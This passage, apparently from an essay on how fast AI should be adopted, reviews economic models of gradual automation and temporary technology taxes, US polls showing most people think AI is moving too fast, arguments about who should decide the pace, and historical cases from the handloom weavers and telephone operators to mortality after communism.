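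The 0.20% gain from slowing automation is small, but helping displaced workers as much in other ways would be expensive. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that the government would have to pay the average automated worker about $19,000, at a total cost of $1.1 trillion. In numerical experiments, they also found that slowing automation brings larger gains when the wages of automated and other workers diverge faster than they did after 1980. Half of the post-1980 divergence took about 15 years. If AI caused the same change in three or four years, the case for slowing down would be stronger than the published figure implies.

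### A tax that fades away

In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) give a more familiar reason to go slowly, which is that money matters more to people who have just lost some. They model the economy as a set of islands, each with its own kind of job. A new technology or cheap imports push wages down on some of the islands, and workers leave those islands at a steady rate. Everyone earns more in the long run, but workers who have not yet left the affected islands suffer in the meantime.

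The best policy in this model is a temporary tax on the new technology. With only one disrupted kind of job, the main part of the formula for the tax rate is:

tax rate ≈ (L × w ÷ m) × (v − 1) × e

Here L is the number of workers still in the disrupted job, w is their wage, m is what firms spend on the technology, and v is the value of an extra pound to these workers compared with its value to the average person. The term e is the percentage by which the workers' wage falls when firms use 1% more of the technology.

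Suppose 1,000 workers earn £30,000 each, firms spend £60 million on the technology, an extra pound is worth one and a half times as much to these workers as to the average person, and e is 0.3. Then the tax should be about 7.5%. When only 100 workers are left and firms spend £120 million, it should be about 0.4%. The tax eventually falls to zero because no workers are left to help.

Lehr and Restrepo calculated the best taxes for two recent American transitions. The tax on machines and software that replaced routine jobs would have been 7.5% to 10% from 1985 to 1995, falling to 1% by 2020 on the fastest schedule. The tax on Chinese imports would have been 5% to 10% from 1991 to 2000, falling to 1% by 2005 on the fastest schedule. The initial rates would have been as high as 15% or 16% if workers had no way to save, borrow or share the risk of being stuck.

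The taxes last so long because workers leave disrupted jobs slowly, at an estimated 2.7% a year for routine jobs and 1.8% for jobs exposed to Chinese competition. On these estimates, automation reduced the welfare of workers in disrupted routine jobs by 1% to 3%, and the tax would have turned that loss into a gain of up to 1%. Chinese competition reduced the welfare of the workers it displaced by about 10%, and the tax would have offset only part of that loss.

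If workers can save, the best policy is to hold automation back completely for about five years. Lehr and Restrepo point out that this is the same as announcing a technology and promising to introduce it gradually, starting six years later. Much of the benefit therefore comes from advance notice, which gives people time to save and change jobs.

Slowing a change can also mislead people. If a tax on a new technology keeps wages up in a declining trade, workers have less reason to leave it. When Lehr and Restrepo allow for this, the best tax falls sooner, and in some cases it becomes a subsidy by 2020. In their model, new workers always start in jobs that the technology has not disrupted, but real applicants could see that architects still earned well and start a seven-year course for a profession that the tax was sustaining only for its existing members.

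A government may also fail to keep to its schedule. Colombia planned to open up to foreign trade gradually in 1990, but its leaders feared that firms would not believe them and that opponents would stop the reform halfway, so they instead cut average effective tariffs by 45 percentage points in two years. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that the best policy would have kept a quarter of the original protection for ten years. The sudden cut would have made sense only if about 20% of workers a year could leave the shrinking industries, and Lehr and Restrepo estimate that about 3% did. But their calculation assumes that the government could have carried out a ten-year plan, which Colombia's leaders doubted. Similarly, people who benefit from a temporary tax on AI would have reason to campaign to make it permanent.

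Slowing automation would not be justified in either model if governments could identify everyone who lost out and pay them enough. But officials can rarely tell whether someone's income fell because of a machine or for some other reason. A tax on the machine helps the people it harms without officials having to identify them.

### Slower use or slower invention

A tax slows the use of a technology that already exists. Many critics of AI want to slow its development instead, and the models provide much less support for that.

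Lehr and Restrepo estimated that if the two technologies had advanced at half the speed, overall welfare would have been 0.42% lower in the case of routine jobs and 0.05% lower in the case of Chinese imports, even without any taxes. Slower progress would have spared some workers a sudden loss, but the losses to everyone else would have been larger.

A tax does less damage than delay because it mostly deters firms that had little to gain. In the example of the 1,000 workers, a tax of £1,000 per job would deter a firm that expected to save £500 by automating, but not one that expected to save £18,000. Delaying the invention would stop both. Unlike delay, the tax also raises money that the government can share out.

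Lehr and Restrepo found that when governments do not tax a new technology, faster progress can raise or lower welfare, so slower invention is not always worse. Faster progress is more likely to raise welfare if displaced workers are not much poorer than others, if they find new work quickly and if the technology improves slowly at first. AI might not meet any of these conditions.

Costinot and Werning (2019), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, were more optimistic. They proved that if a government taxes a new technology in the best possible way, further technical progress is always welcome, even when it hurts the poorest workers most. Roughly, the government can use taxes to limit how far firms adopt the better machines, so having them available can't make society as a whole worse off.

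Unlike Lehr and Restrepo, they were concerned with lasting inequality between people with different skills, not with hardship during a transition. They recommend small taxes of 1% to 3.7% on robots and 0.03% to 0.11% on Chinese imports. According to MIT Economics' *Should we tax robots?*, this surprised Werning, who thought they had "all the potential ingredients for this to be a big tax". In one of their examples, the best tax falls as machines improve, even though inequality is growing.

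"Welcome" here means that society as a whole is better off by the government's own standard, though some people may still lose. The result also depends on the government having the right taxes and using them. Costinot and Werning say that if it has no such tools, and progress leaves even one person worse off, the status quo may be preferable. Slowing invention could then be the best option left, if anyone is able to do it.

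These results make gradualism easier to reconcile with Bostrom's argument about the sick. A temporary tax on building-design software need not delay a cancer drug. But the models assume that a government can tax a technology in the particular jobs it disrupts. That is easier with a welding robot than with a general AI system, which people might use both to plan office blocks and to help analyse drug trials. A tax on every use of the system would slow both. To slow only one, the government would have to tax or regulate specific uses of AI.

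### Going slowly in order to learn

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman give a reason for gradual adoption that is unrelated to displaced workers. They consider a technology that speeds up economic growth but might prove dangerous because people misuse it. Nobody knows at first how great the danger is, and some industries that adopt the technology cannot go back to the old one.

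In their model, society should adopt the technology slowly at first, and usually faster and faster as time passes without a disaster. They also found that if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, society should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly. This differs from Costinot and Werning's result, in which better machines are always beneficial, because Costinot and Werning's model doesn't include disasters.

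If AI is certain to be safe, this argument is much weaker. But it still applies to less dramatic harms, such as the loss of whatever young architects learn by checking drawings. The extra time is wasted, though, if nobody uses the software meanwhile, because people discover some harms only by using it.

### What the models leave out

Models of displaced workers measure welfare mainly by what people can afford to buy. By this measure, an architect who becomes a property manager on the same pay has lost nothing, even if the work is dull and friends no longer ask about it. A trainee who gives up after five years loses only some income, although Belic would count the broken plan as a harm too. Lehr and Restrepo also treat each family as a continuous line of workers who care as much about the next generation as about themselves, so a child's better starting job can offset part of a parent's loss,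 though the parent may not feel it that way.

Slower change could reduce most of these losses, so the models probably understate its value by leaving them out. But they also leave out some benefits of speed. Lehr and Restrepo note that firms often learn from one another's experience with a new technology, so the technology may spread too slowly to begin with. They would apply their tax in addition to any subsidy needed to correct this.

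Slow change does much less for people who want to keep an existing way of life. If a town council cuts its brass band's budget by a tenth of the original amount each year, the band is gone in ten years. Compared with a sudden closure, this gives the players more time to find other bands, and the townspeople more time to raise money or teach the tunes to their children. But if they fail, Cohen's objection is just as strong. A slow decline may even attract less protest, because no single cut seems worth fighting.

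The models also assume that displaced workers can find other work. Beraja and Zorzi's workers move into occupations that machines can't do, where automation has raised wages, and Lehr and Restrepo's move to islands that are better off than before. If AI could do nearly every job more cheaply than people, there would be no such work to move to. In the example of the 1,000 workers, replacing them over ten years would give them a combined 4,500 more years in their old jobs, but they would all still end up without work. Slowing down would then be useful mainly for giving people time to arrange another source of income.

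Even if there is other work, AI may keep disrupting it. Suppose another 1,000 people lose their jobs every five years, while employers still take on only 100 a year. The number of people waiting for work would grow by 500 each time. If the job losses came ten years apart, the last of these people would find work just as the next round began. But an architect who qualified at 25 and retired at 65 could still lose a profession three or four times.

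## The view that the public should decide the pace

Some critics of AI think the people whose lives it is altering should choose its pace, because they never agreed to it. Economists who calculate the best speed for automation look at people's wages and spending, but they don't ask people how fast they would like the world to change. These critics think that question should come first, even if the public's answer differs from the economists'.

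### Evidence of what is good, or a right to decide

People who cite public opinion against moving fast on AI may mean that people's preferences are evidence of what is good for them. Or they may mean that people have a right to decide, even if their choice isn't good for them.

A continuity preference is a wish for the world one knows to continue, or to change only slowly. If most people have this preference, that is some evidence that fast change would make their lives worse in ways that income figures don't measure. For example, an architect knows better than any official whether she would be content managing property for the same pay. Some philosophers go further and hold that a good life consists in getting what one would want if one were well informed. On either view, a preference counts for less if it rests on a mistake, and large enough benefits can outweigh it.

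People can have a right to make a decision even when someone else knows better. A competent adult may refuse an operation, and a surgeon who operates anyway wrongs the patient even if the patient recovers. Many political theorists apply a similar idea to collective decisions through the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. AI affects what schools teach and how employers hire, so by that principle nearly everyone should have a say in how fast it advances.

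The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick thought that being affected by a decision does not in itself give someone a right to a say in it. If four men propose to the same woman, her answer affects all of them, but nobody thinks the five should take a vote. An AI company could likewise argue that its products are its own business. But a rejected suitor can look for someone else, whereas nobody can opt out of a change in what every qualification is worth. Even if each product is a private matter, the combined effect of AI on a society is more like a new law than a marriage.

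Seth Lazar, a philosopher who writes about AI and power, argues that people who hold power over others have to justify what they use it for, how they use it and why they are the ones who hold it. The second demand, which he calls procedural legitimacy, roughly means that they must keep within known limits, and that the people under them must be able to find out what they are doing, challenge it and hold them to account. Suppose the head of an AI company privately worked out a pace that suited both architects and patients, and kept to it. On Lazar's account, people could still object, because nobody outside the company could have checked or reversed the decision.

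Lazar's demand, like the claim to compensation, is easier to press against governments than against any single company. Governments could limit all the companies, so they are also making a choice when they don't.

A public vote on the pace of AI can give the decision democratic legitimacy because everyone has a say, but it can't get each person's consent the way a doctor can get a patient's. If most people voted to slow AI down, those who disagreed would have to live with a pace they never accepted.

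### What people say they want

The AP-NORC Center, a polling organisation, surveyed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026 and found that 64% said AI was developing too quickly in the United States, while 8% said too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Another 27% said "about right" (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say "too quickly", but 54% of Republicans also did.

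Other polls from the same year had very similar results. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February for the Pew Research Center and reported the results in *Americans and AI 2026*. Of those surveyed, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% about right and 2% too slowly, while 16% were not sure. Young adults use AI most, but the share who said "too quickly" was between 61% and 65% in every age group. YouGov (2026) found that 65% held this view in a poll that ended on 1 June, and 71% did on a similar question three weeks earlier.

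The pace has also surprised many people, and people who are surprised by a change have had little chance to plan for it. In a poll published in March, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 51% of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, while 8% thought it was developing more slowly.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults about more advanced systems between 29 September and 5 October 2025, after explaining the main terms to them. According to its report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), only 5% wanted companies to develop such AI as quickly as possible. For superhuman AI, 64% wanted developers either to wait for proof that it was safe and controllable or never to build it. The 64% is made up of 30% who said never and 34% who would allow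 it once it was shown to be safe, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

The institute released these results alongside a public statement on 22 October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in" (Hardin, 2026). The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who has argued for adopting dangerous technologies slowly at first. Steve Bannon, an ally of President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, also signed, as did Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Meghan, several evangelical leaders and the Pope's adviser on AI. Fortune (2025) reported more than 1,000 signatories at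 the launch, and a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety later put the number above 50,000.

Under the statement, even a superintelligence that scientists agreed was safe would have to wait until the public wanted it. The AI researcher Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, left out the need for public support when he described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

Outside the United States, large surveys have mostly asked how people feel about AI, not how fast it should develop. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* covers 25 countries, and according to a summary by the Economics Observatory, concern was more common than excitement in all of them except Israel and South Korea. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, drawing on Ipsos surveys in 30 countries, reports that the share of people who think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks rose between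 2022 and 2025 by 12 percentage points in Germany, 10 in France, 9 in China and 5 in Great Britain. These figures don't show what pace people in these countries would choose, because someone can be excited about AI and still want it to arrive slowly.

### How much weight the answers can bear

Three pollsters found that between 63% and 71% of Americans think AI is moving too fast, so the finding does not depend much on wording. Larger figures are less reliable. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* reports that 77% of people in a 2025 Axios Harris poll favoured slower progress and 23% faster. AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* quotes the slower option as "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time". Getting it right is hard to reject, and the question had no option for approving of the present pace.

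Campaigners can also stretch a result. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, counting everyone except the 5% who wanted development as quickly as possible. But the 95% includes about three in ten people who didn't ask developers to wait for proof of safety or to stop. The institute also found that 73% want "slow, heavily regulated" development, but people who want strict rules without a delay may have agreed with that too.

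"Too fast" can mean too fast for safety, for the law, for schools or for someone's own job. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed about its poll, worried about self-driving trucks taking his work and also brought up the killer robots in *Terminator*. If AI proves safe, that would resolve worries about killer robots but not worries about jobs.

Fear of catastrophe can't explain all of the opposition. In the YouGov poll, 22% agreed that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds superintelligence, so at least 43% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly but did not agree with that prediction. The objections aren't all about living standards either. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 59% of Americans at least somewhat agree that using AI in science and technology will cross boundaries that people should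 not cross, while 35% agree that it will make life worse for the average person. So a minimum of about a quarter of Americans agree with the first statement but not the second.

Still, many people have milder worries about safety. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. None of these polls asked how fast people would want AI to advance if they could be sure it was safe and would make nearly everyone richer. A promise of safety would win over some of the 64%, but nobody knows how many.

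People may also answer a pollster's question without caring much about the subject. When the research firm Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, just over a third ranked AI among their top concerns for the next five years, according to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*. That put AI ahead of immigration, but nearly two-thirds did not choose it.

Many people want things that conflict with a slower pace. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 43% of Americans thought it extremely or very important for their country to lead the world in developing AI. About half of the adults in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to give high priority to technological innovation. Questions like these don't require people to choose between goals. A better test would be to ask how many years they would wait for a cancer drug in exchange for slower change in schools.

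Even a perfect poll would be better evidence of how much stability matters to people than of how labour markets will recover, since the public has no special knowledge of labour markets. Disputes about AI can involve both questions. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed arguments about AI from interviews on a popular podcast and found that disputes over jobs came mostly from different forecasts and different beliefs about causes. For example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the investor Ray Dalio both expected AI to eliminate jobs, but they differed over whether the gains would go to a few people and whether the labour market would recover without government help. They also differed over how to weigh the transition against stability.

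### Using AI is not agreeing to its pace

More than a billion people use AI. Economists often trust what people's choices show they want (revealed preference) over what people say they want (stated preference). By this reasoning, people who complain about AI to pollsters but still use it can't mind it very much.

Among Americans under 30, 66% use chatbots and at least 61% say AI is advancing too quickly, so at least 27% do both. The two can be consistent, because someone can find today's chatbot useful and still wish that the next one would come in five years instead of five months.

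People also don't always freely choose to use AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that 38% of employed Americans use chatbots for tasks at work, where some may have to use what their employer provides. They also found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries above search results, and these summaries appear whether or not anyone asks for them.

People who freely choose to use AI decide only whether they use it themselves. Suppose a country has 10,000 architects, and any of them who uses AI gains £5,000 a year, whatever the others do, but costs every other architect 80p a year by undercutting them. Once all of them use it, each gains £5,000 and loses about £8,000. Each would be about £3,000 better off if nobody used AI, yet an architect who gave it up alone would lose another £5,000.

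This example shows that everyone in a profession can choose to use AI while wishing that the profession had never adopted it. It doesn't show that AI makes society worse off, because clients gain from the lower fees. Each person's choice shows what they prefer given that the others use AI. To find out whether they accept the combined effect, someone would have to offer them a choice about it, for example through a vote, because individual purchases don't offer that choice. Theusch described lacking such a choice when he said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

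Three in ten Americans say chatbots help their productivity, and only one in twenty say chatbots hurt it. That is a good reason not to take the tools away, but few of the people who say AI is moving "too fast" have asked for that.

### Would people be glad afterwards?

Majorities have often opposed changes they later came to value. Most people in Stockholm were against a charge for driving into the city centre, but after a seven-month trial in 2006, a majority of the city's voters chose to keep it. If governments had always waited for public support, people would have missed many improvements.

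This is a serious objection to treating a poll as evidence of what is good for people, because they may be wrong about what they will like. It is a weaker objection to the idea that they have a right to decide, since a patient can refuse an operation even if they would later have been grateful for it. In Stockholm the public did decide, after living both with and without the charge, and while they could still choose either. A town could try AI tutors in a few schools on the same terms, but a country could not so easily try a transformed labour market for seven months and then go back.

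Public approval after a change can also be misleading, because the people who lost most may have died or moved away by the time a pollster asks whether it was worthwhile. Those who grew up after the change have nothing to compare it with.

Those who approve may also have adapted, like the housewife in Amartya Sen's example, and stopped wanting what they can no longer have. AI enthusiasts therefore can't assume that future gratitude will justify ignoring people today. But today's preferences are adaptations too. People who grew up with seven-year professional courses and lifelong careers may want to keep them partly because they have known nothing else. This objection is close to the charge of status quo bias.

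So far Americans have not adapted in this way. The Pew Research Center (2026) found that in December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, 38% felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. That share rose to 52% by the following summer and was still 52% in June 2026, although the share using ChatGPT more than doubled over those three years. The growing optimism in Germany and France might be adaptation, or people there might have learned that AI is more useful than they had thought.

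Asking people while the old option still exists can help separate learning from resignation. If architects who have worked both ways prefer the new one when they could still go back, they have probably learned something. This is a reason to keep some schools and offices running the old way for a time, though that gets harder as the pace of change increases.

### People without a vote

If everyone affected by AI should have a say in its pace, a vote in one country is not enough. Nearly all the polls on AI's pace come from the United States, which has about one in 24 of the world's people. An American vote to slow AI down might delay a malaria vaccine for people in Nigeria, and a vote to speed it up might put call-centre workers in the Philippines out of work. The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that this "all-affected principle", followed consistently, would give almost everyone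 in the world a vote on almost everything.

That is impractical, but leaving the decision with AI companies would give Nigerians even less say than an American election does, since their government can at least lobby the winner. Their exclusion is a reason to seek international agreement, not to let the companies decide.

Future people can't vote, so somebody has to speak for them, and it isn't obvious what they would ask for. They might want to have cures earlier or to inherit a language that fast change would wipe out.

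People who are ill now can vote, but healthy people greatly outnumber them. If the majority slowed all AI to protect their own careers, some sick people could die as a result. Most people who believe in democracy accept that a majority may not do certain things to a minority. A fair vote on the pace would therefore have to treat medical research separately from architecture or advertising, though this doesn't give patients a right to the fastest possible progress in every field.

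It is also unclear whom the public would trust to carry out its decision. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of Americans have little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI effectively, and Labow reports that 39% think neither main party can be trusted to handle it well. Respondents to the Future of Life Institute's survey most often wanted international scientific organisations to determine how advanced AI develops, with national government agencies a close second. That preference is compatible with a public right to decide, because voters can delegate decisions to experts, as they do with interest rates, and take the power back later.

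### Wishes about other people's lives

Some continuity preferences are about how other people should live. A man may want architects to keep drawing by hand although he will never hire one, or want other people's children to have human teachers. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called these external preferences, as opposed to personal preferences about one's own life. He thought counting them would be unfair. If a thousand people want the town's children to have human teachers and only a hundred are parents, the other nine hundred would outvote parents who wanted something else for their own children.

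Americans seem to worry more about AI's effect on society than about its effect on themselves. In the YouGov poll, 37% expected AI to affect them personally for the better and 35% for the worse, while 17% expected mainly positive effects on the economy and 41% mainly negative ones. Some of those who say AI is moving too fast may therefore be thinking of other people's jobs. But they can worry about others' welfare, as a retired teacher might worry about her former pupils' prospects, without wanting to control how those people live.

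Some personal wishes also need other people's cooperation. A Welsh speaker who wants to grow old speaking Welsh needs neighbours who speak it too. Dworkin's distinction is hard to apply here, because the wish is about the speaker's own life but depends on what others do.

### Waiting longer than welfare would justify

If the public decided the pace of AI, its preferences might favour a longer wait than calculations of people's welfare would support. In an online debate about pausing AI, one participant argued that most people don't seem to care much about living far longer or reaching a utopia before they die. The participant said they care a great deal about avoiding the collapse of society, and somewhat about the continuity of human civilisation.

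The participant compared views by asking how much another year of waiting must reduce the risk of catastrophe from AI to be worthwhile. If only the welfare of people alive today counts, and very long lives and great wealth bring diminishing benefits, the reduction must be at least one percentage point. People who care most about the far future would wait for a reduction of only 0.01 to 0.1 points. The participant guessed, with low confidence, that ordinary preferences would require about three times that reduction, or at most roughly 0.3 points.

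Suppose the risk starts at 20% and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The welfare count would then favour waiting about seven years, until the risk fell below 10%, and ordinary preferences would favour about 18 years, until it fell below 3%.

The argument's weak point is its guess about what ordinary people want. Bostrom cites evidence that patients over 80 value extra time more than their relatives think, which suggests that people may care more about living longer once death is near. The argument also depends mostly on the danger of catastrophe. If AI were certain to be safe, the wish for continuity would be the only reason left to wait.

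Someone who wants to keep the present world because of the people in it may still want AI sooner rather than later, if AI could keep those people alive. Another participant in the debate cared less about humanity as a species than about the people, communities and relationships that exist now. Most of these will be gone in a hundred years even without AI, so this participant judged safe AI built a century from now to be worth only half as much as safe AI built tomorrow.

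## Whether faster economic transitions did more harm

The economic models that favour slowing automation assume that people need time to find new work. Only historical evidence can show whether people did better when they had more time. The ideal test would compare two similar towns that lost the same trade, one in two years and the other in twenty. Researchers would track all the trade's former workers for the rest of their lives and count their lost wages, early deaths and abandoned plans.

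Nobody has run an experiment that varies only the speed of an economic transition, so researchers have to learn from transitions that happened for other reasons, and these seldom differ in speed alone. A town that loses 2,000 jobs in ten years has gone through a faster change than one that loses 500, but also a larger one. Countries also don't choose their speed at random. A capable government may reform quickly because it is able to, while a weak one may do so in a panic or let its opponents delay everything. If people fare better in a country that reformed quickly, the reason may be its government rather than the speed of reform.

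A fair comparison also has to wait until both changes are over. Five years after the trade starts to decline, the fast town will look worse because most of the slow town's losses are still to come.

### Wages in industrial Britain

Britain's Industrial Revolution is the usual example of a change that made a country richer while most workers waited decades to benefit. According to *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009), output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, but real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12%. Allen named this lag after Friedrich Engels, who described it in his 1845 book on the English working class. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

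Speed alone does not explain the lag. The table gives Allen's estimates of growth per year.

| Period | Output per worker | Real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Workers did worst in the thirty years before 1830, but output per worker grew fastest after that, so fast growth doesn't seem to have held wages back. Output per worker is only a rough guide to disruption, though, because it doesn't measure how many people had to change trades.

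Allen attributes the lag in wages to a shortage of capital. The new methods needed machines, buildings and housing for workers, which firms could not easily replace with extra labour. That made capital scarce and profitable, and profits rose from about 20% of national income to over 40%. Capitalists saved and invested part of those profits. By the middle of the century there was enough capital to match the new technology, and wages began to rise with output. On this account, slower invention might have let investment keep up, but it might also have prolonged the lag, since the high profits paid for the investment that ended it.

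Other historians blame bad luck. Wars with France and poor harvests made food expensive early in the nineteenth century, and the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, kept it expensive until 1846. Allen's model reproduces the course of wages without including any of these factors, so he suspects that they were incidental. But a model can match the data even if it omits a real cause, and expensive food would have reduced what wages could buy.

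Economic historians also disagree about whether workers lost ground at all. Gregory Clark thinks that wages grew faster and output more slowly than in Allen's figures, which would mean that workers gained ground. Allen finds Clark's figures unconvincing. In *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2022), Nicholas Crafts takes a position between them. He agrees with Allen that output per worker grew faster than the amount workers could buy, but finds that labour's share of national income changed little. Pay roughly kept up with the value of what workers made, but its buying power grew more slowly than output because the prices of what workers consumed rose relative to the prices of what they made.

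Crafts concludes that the British Industrial Revolution is not a good example of rapid labour-saving progress seriously damaging labour's share of income. Productivity was growing by less than 1% a year, so even if Allen is right about wages, the period is mostly evidence about a slow transition.

### The handloom weavers

National averages don't show what happened in particular trades. In the 1770s a handloom weaver in Lancashire earned about as much as a farm worker. Then spinning machines made yarn cheap, merchants needed far more weavers to turn it into cloth, and weavers' pay rose sharply. Historians call the years around 1800 the weavers' golden age. *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom* (Allen, 2018) argues that this high pay made it worthwhile to develop a machine to replace the weavers, because even a fairly inefficient power loom could make money if it saved such expensive labour.

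By 1820 handloom weavers made up a tenth of the male workforce, and their earnings were collapsing. Allen (2021), in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, describes how people kept working at their old trades as pay fell, because "it was, after all, what they could do". Many weavers who gave up went into stocking knitting, which was easy to learn. They drove down knitters' pay, and by the 1840s the knitters were also poor. Steam-powered factories later replaced the knitters' hand-operated frames.

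Lacemakers had even less chance of competing. At the start of the century, a woman working by hand could make five meshes of plain net a minute. The steam-powered machines of the 1850s made 40,000, and the price of a square yard of lace had fallen from 100 shillings to sixpence, one two-hundredth as much.

Historians disagree about how long most weavers suffered. Duncan Bythell argued in *The Handloom Weavers* (1969) that cotton weavers left the trade fairly quickly once power looms spread, because Lancashire's growing industries offered them other work. If so, the men who stayed at their looms for decades were not typical.

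The weavers' trade took decades to disappear, but that did not protect the people in it, which is a problem for the view that gradual change does less harm. High pay during the golden age encouraged men to become weavers shortly before the power loom made their skills worthless, and many who left took up another trade that was also about to disappear. More time would have helped them only if they had known which trades would last.

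### Telephone operators

In 1920 about 4% of young, white, American-born working women were telephone operators, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Over the next twenty years AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, introduced dial telephones in more than half of its network, one exchange at a time. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares cities that switched at different dates with cities that had not switched by 1940. Small cities usually switched all at once, in a few minutes. The number of young women working as operators then fell by 50% to 80%.

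To find out what happened to women already in the job, Feigenbaum and Gross used online family trees to trace operators from one census to the next, even when they had changed their names on marriage. They compared each operator with working women of a similar age and background in the same neighbourhood. The switch made operators about 8 percentage points less likely to be in the same job by the next census. Among those over 25, it reduced the chance of having any paid work by about 7 points. Those who still had work were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paid occupation.

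A government survey covered 78 women who had lost their jobs in two cities. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were working for the telephone company again, 33 had found work in other industries, and 27 had done neither. Many of the women had spent time unemployed and then earned less than before.

Women who reached working age after the switch did much better. They became typists, secretaries and waitresses, and about as many of them had jobs as young women did before the switch. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that wages in these occupations fell, though wage data from the period are limited. Much of the growth in a city's secretarial work came in industries that had not previously employed secretaries there.

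This result is uncertain. The switch cut the share of women aged 16 to 25 who worked as operators by 0.66 percentage points. The best estimate is that their total employment rose by 0.03 points, with a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way. A full recovery therefore fits the figures best, but they don't quite rule out that nothing replaced the lost jobs. Where the Great Depression was most severe, young women's employment fell after the switch.

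The study isolates the effect of automation well, because it compares operators with neighbouring working women who lived through the same local economy. It is less informative about speed, because it compares a sudden change with no change rather than a slow one. The one hint about speed comes from large cities, which switched piecemeal over several years and where Feigenbaum and Gross found similar results for young women. But they followed individual operators only in small cities, so nobody knows whether a piecemeal switch was easier on women who already had the job.

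Operator turnover was also high, reaching 40% a year, and many women stopped paid work when they married, so most operators would not have stayed for a career anyway. The same transition might have done more harm in an occupation that people spend seven years training for and expect to keep until they retire.

### Deaths after communism

The countries of eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union come closest to the ideal test, because after 1989 more than twenty of them moved from central planning to markets at different speeds. The harm included deaths as well as lost wages. *Mass Privatization and the Postcommunist Mortality Crisis* (King, Stuckler and Hamm, 2006) cites a United Nations figure of 3.2 million deaths in the 1990s that would not have happened if death rates had stayed at their 1989 level. IZA World of Labor's *The mortality crisis in transition economies* puts the excess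 at ten million. Unusually, the rise mainly affected working-age men rather than infants and old people. The men died of heart disease, alcohol poisoning, accidents, murder and suicide.

In a 2009 *Lancet* study of 25 countries, David Stuckler, Lawrence King and Martin McKee blamed rapid mass privatisation for a rise in deaths. Some of the countries had handed much of their state industry to private owners within a couple of years. In those countries, death rates among working-age men rose by 12.8% in the short term, according to the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine's *Countries undergoing economic change urged to limit social and health costs* (2009). In the five worst-affected countries (Russia, Kazakhstan, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania), male death rates rose by 42% and unemployment roughly tripled.

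One proposed explanation for the deaths is that people lost their jobs, and with them the health care that many workplaces had provided. Privatisation was not linked to deaths in countries where at least 45% of people belonged to a social organisation. Friends and fellow members may have helped people cope. But countries with many clubs and churches probably also differed in other ways, such as how well their governments worked.

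From the beginning, the estimates varied widely with the statistical method. In their 2006 paper, King and colleagues used one method to calculate that mass privatisation had cut life expectancy by 0.86 years, and another to calculate that it had cut it by 5.14 years. Other things that could also affect life expectancy were changing at the time. Between 1990 and 1994, for instance, the price of alcohol in Russia fell by 58% relative to other prices.

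Earle and Gehlbach (2010), in *Mass Privatisation and the Post-Communist Mortality Crisis*, reanalysed the 2009 data with three changes. They recalculated which countries had privatised quickly, allowed a short delay before a policy could affect deaths, and accounted for each country's own trend in death rates. According to the World Bank's *The dubious link between privatization and mortality*, any one of these changes greatly weakened the link between privatisation and mortality, and any two removed or reversed it.

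Earle and Gehlbach also found no sign that privatisation had raised death rates in the Russian regions where it went furthest, and little evidence that it had caused unemployment. In a letter to *The Lancet*, *Did Mass Privatisation Really Increase Post-Communist Mortality?* (2010), they pointed out that even in the original study, the link appeared only in the former Soviet Union, not in central and eastern Europe. Gerry, Mickiewicz and Nikoloski's *Did Mass Privatisation really increase post-Communist male mortality?* (2010) used the same data and also rejected the claim.

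These criticisms are serious, but adjusting for national trends can remove a real effect as well as a false one. If job losses wore people down over several years, the deaths they caused would look like part of a trend. Stuckler told RFE/RL that he and his colleagues had claimed an association and had been careful not to call it a direct cause. They answered their critics again in *The disappearing health effects of rapid privatisation* (Stuckler, King and McKee, 2012), subtitled "a case of statistical obscurantism?"

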